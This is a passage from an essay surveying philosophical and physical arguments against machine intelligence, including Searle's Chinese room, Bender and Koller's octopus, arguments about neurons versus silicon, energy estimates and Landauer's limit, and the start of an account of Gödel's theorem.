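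If Lewis is wrong, and there is a fact about pain that nobody can know without feeling it, then the denier's most promising example of a task that machines can't do is first-hand reporting. Pearce admires people who take unfamiliar drugs and describe the results, and a machine without experience would be lying if it presented such a description as its own experience. But it could give the drug to volunteers and study what they say. With a good enough emulation of a volunteer's brain, it could even print the words that the volunteer would have used, and a pharmacologist could learn just as much from them.

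A patient may want comfort from a nurse who has also been in pain, and would feel cheated to learn that the nurse had never felt anything, even if the nurse said the right words. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) expects that unconscious AI would leave people some jobs like this, where customers care who does the work even if a machine could provide the same service. Hoel wants engineers to build AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious. He thinks such an AI, however intelligent, would know that it might be missing something fundamental about life, and he counts this as an advantage because it might make the AI more cautious.

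Someone who denies that machines can match human intelligence can truthfully say that an unfeeling machine could never be a fellow sufferer, and can count being one as part of "human intelligence". Rapaport lists phenomenal consciousness as a possible exception to his claim that nobody has shown any essential part of cognition to be uncomputable, though he suspects that qualia may belong to the way a thinker is built and not to thinking. But being a fellow sufferer is different from being able to diagnose, treat or console one, and a machine could do all three as well as the best human nurse unless its lack of feeling led to some mistake.

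## Symbols without understanding

A machine that feels nothing might still understand what people write to it, or at least seem to. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding. He supported this with a story about a man in a locked room, which philosophers have debated ever since.

### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer questions of this kind because it had stored information about restaurants. Some researchers held that it literally understood the stories. Searle called this position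 "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols look like squiggles to him.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
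3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know any of this.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

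The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the normal way. The two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. For the Chinese stories he has done everything a computer would do, so Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't understand them either.

The argument he draws from this has three premises and a conclusion:

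1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, whatever words someone uses to express it.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. He calls the way beliefs and desires are about things "intentionality", and he thinks any intentionality a computer seems to have is really in the minds of its programmers and users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism in general, especially the version that treats minds as information-processing systems.

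### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle presented the example to AI researchers before he published it, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some at Berkeley said the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

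This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person can. But a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A kidney, for example, weighs about 150 grams, while the person it belongs to weighs far more. Searle considered the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His opponents deny this, so repeating it doesn't settle the dispute. His stronger point was to ask what positive reason they had, apart from the system's good answers, for thinking that it understands.

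The memorising is also much harder to picture than Searle suggests. A language model with 100 billion stored numbers does roughly 200 billion calculations to produce one fragment of a word. At one calculation per second, a person would need over 6,000 years for each fragment. Speed may make no difference in principle, as Searle could reply, but nobody has reliable intuitions about what would be happening inside such a person.

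Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot, with a camera to see and arms and legs to act. Searle pointed out that they had tacitly given up on strong AI by adding causal connections with the world to the handling of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

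The most important reply for the emulation argument came from Berkeley and MIT. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. If we deny that the machine understands Chinese, it seems we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes, with each connection corresponding to a synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding.

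Someone who accepts the emulation argument can let Searle have all this. The pipes still deliver the answers.

### What Searle concedes about behaviour

Searle stipulates that the Chinese answers from the man in the room are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. His argument depends on this, because he wants to show that perfect answers don't prove understanding. The man may follow any program, including one that reasons its way to each answer, so the argument doesn't rely on a trick like Block's look-up table.

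Near the end of "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle concedes that a system could have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all". His example is the adding machine on his desk, which calculates without understanding numbers. When his critics combined their replies into a robot with a simulated brain and fully human behaviour, he agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned that it ran on a program.

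The Chinese room doesn't show that programs will fall short of people at any task, because Searle supposes, without proving it, that a program could answer as well as a person. Someone who says that computers will never write good history because they don't understand the past may be right, but needs a different argument. The man in the room could write history in Chinese without understanding it.

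Searle accepts that artificial minds are possible. He thinks that humans are machines, and that an artefact with neurons enough like ours could think. He says that some other chemistry might also produce thought, and calls this an empirical question. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself to make something think.

### Bishop's pixies

J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, has argued that if running a program were enough for consciousness, consciousness would be almost everywhere. *Dancing with pixies* builds on Hilary Putnam's claim that every physical system can count as carrying out every computation of a certain simple kind. Bishop defends the weaker claim that any open physical system can count as carrying out a single run of a program, with a particular input, over a limited time.

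Suppose a robot looks at an apple, and its program goes through four states, A, B, A and C. Meanwhile a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77. We can make a key in which 80 stands for A, 79 for B, 78 for A again and 77 for C. Under this key, the tea has gone through the same states as the robot's program. If those states were enough to give the robot an experience of the apple, the tea had one too, and so did everything else that went through four different states. Bishop calls these experiences pixies. He thinks we should deny that they exist, and therefore reject the claim that computation produces consciousness.

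Chalmers, one of Bishop's critics, objects that a real computation involves more than the states that happen to occur. If the robot had seen a banana, its program would have gone through different states, while the tea would have cooled in the same way. A defender of Bishop could reply that the banana part of the program did nothing while the robot was looking at the apple, so it is odd to suppose that it affected what the robot felt. The dispute over which physical systems count as running a program remains open.

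The outcome of this argument doesn't change what machines can do. The argument starts with a robot that already interacts with the world, and is only about whether the robot feels anything. Nobody could steer the robot with the tea, because we can't write the key until we know what the robot did.

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop predicts a permanent "humanity gap" between computers and people. He expects computers to keep getting better at tasks such as chess, driving and weather forecasting, but thinks a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. He bases this on the pixies argument, the Chinese room and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. The first two can't support the prediction, since both allow a machine to behave exactly as a person does. The prediction therefore depends on Penrose's argument, the only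 one of the three that identifies something people can do and computers supposedly can't.

### Simulation and instantiation

Searle argued that people confuse simulating a process with producing it. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and that there is no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to turn this complaint into a proof about consciousness. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it, which means having the physical processes that make up consciousness. Lerchner has said that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

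His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A computer's physical states, such as voltages, are not symbols in themselves. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices.
2. They become symbols only when someone sorts them into a finite alphabet and gives the letters a meaning. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.
3. A mapmaker needs concepts, and concepts come from experience. Someone who has the concept of red has seen red things and picked out what they have in common.
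4. So computation depends on a conscious being, and can't be what produces consciousness in the first place.

Lerchner thinks his argument improves on Searle's, which relied on the intuition that something is missing from the Chinese room. It also differs from Seth's suggestion that consciousness depends on being alive, because Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical make-up. He thinks adding a robot body wouldn't be enough, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn the model into an atmosphere.

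A functionalist can accept that labels come from people and still reject the conclusion. Functionalists care about what causes what, and a chip's voltages cause one another whether or not anyone labels them. Lerchner replies that someone must decide which differences count, for example that 2.0 and 2.1 volts are the same symbol. But the next component in the chip may respond to both voltages in the same way without anyone's decision. Lerchner accepts that circuits settle into stable states like this, but says that stable states aren't yet an alphabet. That is true, but he still has to show that a mind needs an alphabet and that stable states aren't enough.

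Lerchner sets no limit on machine performance. He expects highly capable AGI, which he describes as a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool". His account of how computers work explains why a lack of experience wouldn't limit it. He writes that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. If voltages alone determine what the machine does next, a lack of feeling can't cause it to give a wrong answer.

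His best example also shows where the comparison with storms fails. A chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, which matters to a hungry person. But a simulated mathematician, as in the reply to Ross, would produce proofs that people could use, and most of what people want from intelligence is more like a proof than like glucose.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes an argument that sounds like Searle's but, unlike his, predicts failure. It distinguishes the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which it defines as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out that intention. The paper argues that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, because the connection between words and the world isn't in the data.

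Searle had assumed that a machine could handle symbols well enough to pass for someone who understands them. Bender and Koller disagreed, writing that a system that learned only from form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

Bender and Koller illustrate the point with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

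The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in response to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the words. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and Bender and Koller say A would have discovered the deception if the bear hadn't eaten her first.

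They put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

### What happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They wrote in an appendix that such arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text. This was their most definite prediction, and it was proved wrong within weeks. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) describes how the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their questions on GPT-3, the next model in the series. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

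Michael thought the need for coaxing supported Bender and Koller to some extent, since a friend who needs careful prompting isn't much use in an emergency. But he also pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the web, which is a different task from being helpful. In a thriller, "You're not going to get away with this!" is a plausible next line. A model may have the knowledge to give advice and still not give any, because nothing in the text so far suggests that advice comes next.

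Michael defends the octopus story differently, saying that it illustrates the thesis and isn't meant as an exam. In an online discussion of the paper, Koller restated the prediction, saying that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" that the system didn't learn meaning. This is much safer than the claim about arithmetic, because it implies that the machine will fail some test but not which test or when, so no success could refute it. Bender and Koller had claimed that no system could learn meaning from form alone, but *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) complains that other researchers cite the thesis as if it described a fault in particular models that a better training method might fix.

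Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, questions that claim. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what they were or being able to touch them. Many theories fitted what they saw, including false ones that put the Earth at the centre, but by preferring simpler theories astronomers eventually found a better one. An octopus could do the same with messages. It might notice that some words turn up when the tide changes, work out which words are about tides, and then move on to conversations about the moon and physics. Guerzhoy admits that feeling the tide is a kind of cheating, so he asks his students whether constants such as π, which are the same everywhere, could give the octopus a start instead.

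Guerzhoy's other evidence is that small language models have since learned to add from examples. He concludes that if there is a barrier to learning about the world from text, nobody understands it well. This modest conclusion seems right. The comparison with astronomy doesn't prove that text contains enough information, but Bender and Koller had said that learning meaning from text was impossible, and it is up to them to show that.

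Later experiments have looked for something between copying and full understanding. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models without giving any examples. They designed the rules so that a model relying on familiar word patterns would tend to get the answer wrong, and ran each task 50 times per model. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though familiar patterns often led the models into errors. Even a model not trained to follow instructions shifted in the right direction, though more weakly. Zimmerman and colleagues think this refutes the idea that language models only recombine surface patterns, but they don't claim that the models understand as people do.

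Research on language and vision models also bears on whether the octopus could ever recognise a coconut. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and vision models represent pictures the same way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the lists for words onto the lists for pictures accurately enough to find the right visual concept from a word. If so, text alone captures much of how things in the world resemble one another. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses at length the further question of whether capturing these resemblances amounts to representing the things themselves.

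Even if Bender and Koller are right that a machine cannot learn meaning from text alone, it could still learn meaning in other ways. They write that language models may well turn out to be important parts of a system that understands language as people do, provided that something connects its words to the world. Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, so they fall outside the argument.

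### If intelligence means understanding

The definition objection is hard to use against Searle, because he made a similar complaint about his opponents. Some of them said that if brains have special causal powers, engineers will one day build devices with those powers and call the result AI. Searle replied that this makes strong AI's claim trivial. The claim had been interesting because it was "a precise, well defined thesis" that mental processes are computations on symbols, and he had argued only against that thesis.

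Searle doesn't define understanding as precisely, but he gives clear cases, which are enough for his purposes. He understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and his car understands nothing. The claim that intelligence requires understanding in this sense, and that no program has it, is clear and could well be true.

Searle says in a footnote to his paper that understanding normally involves both having certain mental states and getting things right, but that he will discuss only the mental states. His claim therefore leaves out getting things right, which is the part that matters for functional intelligence.

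Bender and Koller's definition is more useful here, because working out what someone intends affects what one does next. But it leads to a different conclusion about Searle's room. If the room's answers always fit what the people outside meant to ask, then something inside it is working out their intentions, even if it isn't the man.

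## Whether the material matters: neurons, silicon and energy

Searle held that a program can't produce understanding unless it runs on something with the right causal powers, but he said little about what those powers are. Philosophers and neuroscientists have since described in detail what neurons do and chips don't, and some conclude that digital hardware will never support human-like intelligence.

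They argue against two related ideas, multiple realisability and substrate independence. Multiple realisability is the thesis that very different physical systems can have the same mental state. In the usual example, if an octopus can feel pain with a brain quite unlike ours, then pain can't be one particular kind of human brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how philosophers used this thesis against the theory that mental states simply are brain states, and then in support of functionalism. Substrate independence is the broader claim that thinking doesn't depend on any particular material, so silicon organised in the right way would do as well as neurons.

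It helps to separate two claims about silicon:

- Silicon could copy the fine workings of a brain.
- Silicon could match what a brain achieves.

If silicon could copy a brain well enough, it could match one, but it might also do so without copying. A pocket calculator beats any clerk at multiplication while working differently inside. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a similar point about chess. A move is the same whether a screen shows it, a voice announces it or a hand makes it, but this doesn't mean that different materials could carry out the same thinking behind it.

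### Replacing neurons with chips

The best-known argument that material doesn't matter comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He wanted to show that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He began by supposing the opposite:

1. A silicon robot has exactly the same organisation as a person watching a basketball game, but feels nothing.
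2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones. Then they replace the neuron next to it, and so on until only chips are left.
3. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
4. The person starts with vivid experiences and ends up like the robot, with none. So the experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade away.

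If a person's conscious experiences vanish suddenly as silicon chips replace their neurons, then replacing a single neuron can end all of that person's experience. If the experiences fade instead, then someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where he used to see bright red but still insists that he sees bright red. Joe is awake, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the fully silicon robot must be conscious.

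Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's head could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do only what the neurons they replaced did.

A second version targets people who think the robot has experiences but different ones, such as seeing blue where a person sees red. On their view, if surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the experience noticeably. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit for that step next to the original neurons, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person's organisation is the same in both positions, so they would never notice,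 even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

Both versions concern experience, and both assume chips that affect their neighbours exactly as neurons do. In a dispute about intelligence, that assumption is the one that needs proof, because if such chips are possible, the final robot can do whatever the person could, whether or not its experiences faded along the way. Chalmers saw little evidence that neurons do anything a chip couldn't. He added that his principle would still hold if they did, since it covers only systems with the same organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires.

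### What neurons do besides firing

Neuroscientists have mostly studied the electrical spikes that neurons send, partly because spikes are easy to record. Artificial neural networks copy little else. Cao argues that the brain relies on many other processes. Nitric oxide, a gas, carries signals by spreading through the tissue without crossing a synapse. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate synapses and directly affect startle responses in fruit flies. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Neurons also keep changing as they work, so a chip that replaced one would have to copy both what the neuron does now and how it would have changed over the years.

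The more jobs a part has, the fewer materials can do all of them. In 1967 Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. Cao thinks this looks much less likely now that we know how thoroughly the brain mixes signalling with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps its cells alive.

*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) describes this chemistry as taking place in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. The results vary slightly each time, and the system changes a little whenever it does something. Engineers design computers to avoid both effects.

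Godfrey-Smith claims that a silicon system wouldn't do everything a brain does, not that silicon would be the wrong material for a system that did. In his view, Joe's behaviour would drift further from the original with every chip, at least in its timing and variability, so Chalmers can't assume that it stays the same. A careful enough observer could also detect a difference when the switch was flipped.

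In a recent proposal called "biological computationalism", Milinkovic and Aru draw a similar contrast, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). They point out that a digital computer has separate levels, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. In a brain, everything from the channels in a cell's membrane to brain-wide rhythms is so closely connected that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They think consciousness may need computation of this kind, but they allow that a material other than living tissue might provide it.

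Engineers have begun to build devices that work more like neurons, and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes several. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responded to an electric current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. In 2020 another team connected an artificial device to living cells that release dopamine, forming a synapse whose strength changed in response to the dopamine. SpiNNaker2, a large machine of this general type, has up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish. None of these devices copies everything on Cao's list. But engineers can use chemistry too, so a limit on digital chips would not apply to every artificial system.

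### How far the objection reaches

The biological details give strong reason to doubt that digital chips could copy a brain exactly, but Chalmers's emulation argument requires only that the copy approximate the brain's patterns of behaviour. Seth lists continuous electromagnetic fields and precise timing among the things a digital computer might miss, though he accepts that computers can approximate many such processes.

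The brain can keep working through some changes in its chemistry. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, one of the brain's chemical signals, and a mild fever speeds up reactions throughout the brain, yet neither stops people from doing arithmetic. Enough alcohol does, so some of the chemistry clearly matters. Nobody knows how much of it an emulation of the brain would have to include.

The computing power required is a more serious problem. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and a brain contains vast numbers of proteins. If an emulation had to follow them all, there might never be a computer big enough to run it. This would make the emulation intractable rather than uncomputable. Campero and colleagues point out that the objection from biological complexity can be strong or weak. It might mean that no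 digital system could do the brain's computation in a reasonable time, or only that engineers will have to choose their algorithms carefully.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that the details must matter because evolution could not afford to waste them:

1. Nervous systems use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured brains that get the most out of their materials.
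2. The way to get the most out of a material is to use its particular physical properties to carry information.
3. Another kind of material lacks those properties, and simulating them costs far too much.
4. So human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware.

She illustrates the second step with a person signalling by moving a forearm. The arm conveys one bit at a time if only two positions count, and much more if every angle counts, limited only by how well the onlooker can tell the angles apart. But a code that uses every angle would be hard to transfer to something that doesn't bend.

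The argument is plausible as far as efficiency goes, but evolution also favored reliable brains. If every molecular detail carried information, every small disturbance would corrupt that information. Chirimuuta admits that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, and she cites a very simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Silicon may be bad at imitating neurons, but it doesn't follow that it is bad at thinking. It has useful properties of its own, such as switching millions of times faster than neurons fire.

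Her conclusion is also limited to "human-like AGI", by which she means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She writes that her argument doesn't rule out "an alien form of information processing" that we might want to call intelligence. AGI in the usual sense could be alien in this way. Cao likewise says she is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about machines matching very specific abilities under restricted conditions. Godfrey-Smith goes further and says that a robot can really perceive, learn and remember, in a broad sense of those words, without a metabolism.

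The biological objection applies mainly to copying brains and barely affects other designs. It does weaken the emulation argument, which can't show that AGI is possible if brains take too many resources to copy. Defenders of AGI would then have to rely on the success of machines that aren't copies, or on devices made from something more like living tissue.

### Energy and substrate independence

Chirimuuta's argument builds on one by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who reasoned in 2022 that substrate independence is false because thinking takes energy:

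1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material substrate.
3. So information processing depends on the material substrate.

Thagard concedes that this isn't a strict proof, because one thing can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. By "depends" he means that a change in one causes an important change in the other. In that sense he is right, since the same calculation can take far more energy on one device than on another, which matters to an animal with limited food or a company paying for electricity. Mathematical results about Turing machines can't settle the matter either, because they don't account for energy.

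But an important difference in energy use need not change what a system can do. Two computers that use different amounts of electricity can find the same proof. Thagard accepts this. He says that his argument does not make AI impossible and that engineers might achieve full AI by methods that ignore how human minds work. He mainly rejects the assumption that anything a brain does must be practical in some other material.

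### A power station for every thought

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, tried to calculate the cost. They start from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates parts of a mouse's brain in great detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to get through one second of the neurons' activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to a human brain of 100 billion neurons and then apply a formula:

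Power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers × number of people to outdo × margin

They assume that a brain uses 12 watts and that a computer is 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient. They set the margin at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

| What the machine has to do | Power in watts |
|---|---|
| Simulate a human brain about 30,000 times slower than real time | 2.7 × 10^9 |
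| Outdo one person by a factor of 3 | 9.7 × 10^14 |
| Outdo 8 billion people by a factor of 3 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| For comparison: all power stations in the United States in 2022 | 1.2 × 10^12 |

The largest of these figures is about 2 percent of the Sun's total output, but on Stiefel and Coggan's own assumptions the results should all be about four times smaller. Their simulated human brain uses 2.7 billion watts, which is 225 million times the 12 watts a real one uses, but they give the ratio as 900 million before correcting for speed. With the correct ratio, a machine that outdid one person would still need some 200 times the power of all American power stations combined.

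Stiefel and Coggan's most important assumption, which they state openly, is that a machine must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a brain. They agree that it needn't copy the brain's structure, but they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. They give little evidence for the assumption, and it is doubtful. A calculator can multiply without simulating a clerk's brain. Similarly, a machine that only has to find a proof or plan a journey may not need the voltages and currents that the Blue Brain computer calculated for its simulated cells.

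Today's chips show how much depends on this assumption. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 synapses. Storing one byte for each would take about 1,250 of these chips, which would draw just under a megawatt, not counting cooling. Neurons fire about once a second on average, so these chips could also update a simple model of every synapse in real time. A simulation as detailed as the Blue Brain Project's would need nearly 100 million times as much power to keep up with a real brain. Nobody knows which of the two is closer to what human-level intelligence requires, and it might require less than either.

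Machines already use less energy than people for some tasks. An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed would use about 1.4 joules for the 200 billion calculations that a large language model may need to produce one fragment of a word. A person who types 40 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses 30 joules a word. But a model that reasons at length may write a hundred fragments for every one it shows the user, and it would then use more energy than the person. People also need much less energy to learn. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, while training a large language model can take thousands of times as much, although that energy is shared across everyone who uses the model.

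Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and the 2 megawatts of a large computing cluster, a ratio of more than 100,000. But such a cluster can serve thousands of people at once, so we can't tell from its total power how much energy each task uses. The language models that reached gold-medal standard in mathematics olympiads ran in existing data centres, which use far less electricity than a country.

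Stiefel and Coggan expect superintelligence to require a new technology, probably one that imitates the way living cells compute. They don't think it is "impossible in principle", so their argument, even if it were sound, would describe a limit of present-day chips.

### The physical limit

Physics does set a minimum price for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

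Minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Body temperature is 310 kelvin, so the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain that uses 20 joules a second could therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second.

If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses passes on one signal a second, Landauer's limit allows a 20-watt machine about 70 million bit erasures for every signal. This suggests that such a machine could do far more than a brain, but only if matching the work of one signal takes far fewer than 70 million erasures. Cao and Godfrey-Smith would object that a great deal of chemistry contributes to each signal.

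Suppose all the brain's chemistry contributes to its computation. A cell gets roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules from splitting one molecule of ATP. If the brain erased one useful bit with every molecule it split, its energy use per bit would be within a factor of 30 of the physical minimum. A machine running on 20 watts would then have much less room to exceed the human level. But a machine can use more than 20 watts. A one-megawatt machine has 50,000 times as much power as a brain, so the limit on how many bits it can erase per second is also 50,000 times higher.

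Chips are still far from this limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for one operation, which at the limit is enough for more than 200 million erasures, far more than one operation needs. The limit may also be avoidable, since it applies to erasing information and a computer could in principle avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such a computer could be fast enough.

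The calculation shows only that Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, doesn't cap machine intelligence at the human level. It doesn't show how to build a better chip or how many erasures a good idea takes, and a machine could erase bits at the maximum rate without doing anything intelligent. Some physicists have suggested that neurons exploit quantum processes. That would change the estimate of how much a brain computes, but the brain would still need energy to erase information.

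### Naming a task for silicon

Most of these authors give no definition of intelligence that a silicon machine could fail to meet. Godfrey-Smith writes mainly about subjective experience and doesn't say which problems a machine without a metabolism couldn't solve. He makes the testable prediction that silicon would differ from a brain in the fine timing and variability of its behaviour, but a machine could differ from people in those ways and still do their work. Chirimuuta includes consciousness and understanding in her definition of human-like AGI, so a machine could do everything people do and still not qualify.

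In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) defines intelligence more practically, as the ability to generalise, identify causes and adapt. He objects to claims about superintelligent software because what a program does depends on the hardware that runs it. This is a fair warning against treating programs as independent of hardware, but a computer has both, and researchers can test whether the two together generalise well.

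Stiefel and Coggan treat intelligence as the product of a very large number of computations. This lets them make their estimate, but it also assumes the estimate's conclusion. If a machine matched people with much less computing, they would have to say that it wasn't as intelligent. However, they also write that building a footpath, with its planning, tools and varied materials, takes more computing than any AI system could manage in 2023. A robot that laid a good path on the power of a car battery would refute their estimate of what the task requires.

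The other test these arguments suggest is whether a machine can do a person's work using only as much energy as a brain. Today's silicon would fail this test at most jobs, and if Chirimuuta is right, digital chips always will. This would affect who can afford AGI and how many copies could run at once, but a machine that needs a thousand times a brain's power could still do a scientist's job.

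## Gödel's theorem, mathematical insight and non-computable physics

Lucas and Penrose argue that for any computer, however fast, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can never prove but that people can see to be true. Their arguments rest on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They name a problem that they think a silicon machine would get wrong, which people who argue from energy or chemistry rarely do.

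### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting formulas, and exact rules for deriving more formulas from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A computer can list every formula that follows from the axioms, one by one, so every formal system corresponds to a Turing machine. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if everything it proves is true.

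Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that matters here, is that if a formal system F is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, then some true sentence about whole numbers has no proof in F. Gödel showed how to write such a sentence, usually called G(F):

1. Give every formula and every proof a number. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 3. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2^1 × 3^3 × 5^1 = 270, and anyone can recover the formula by splitting 270 into its prime factors.
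2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the number of a proof of formula x" is equivalent to a statement of pure arithmetic about x and y.
3. Write a formula D(x) that means "F has no proof of what you get by putting the number x into formula x".
4. D has a number too. Call it d, and put it into D. The result is G(F), which means that F has no proof of what you get by putting d into formula d. But what you get is G(F) itself.

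So G(F) in effect states that F can't prove G(F). If F did prove it, the proof would have a number, and F could verify by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G(F). F would then also prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore can't prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

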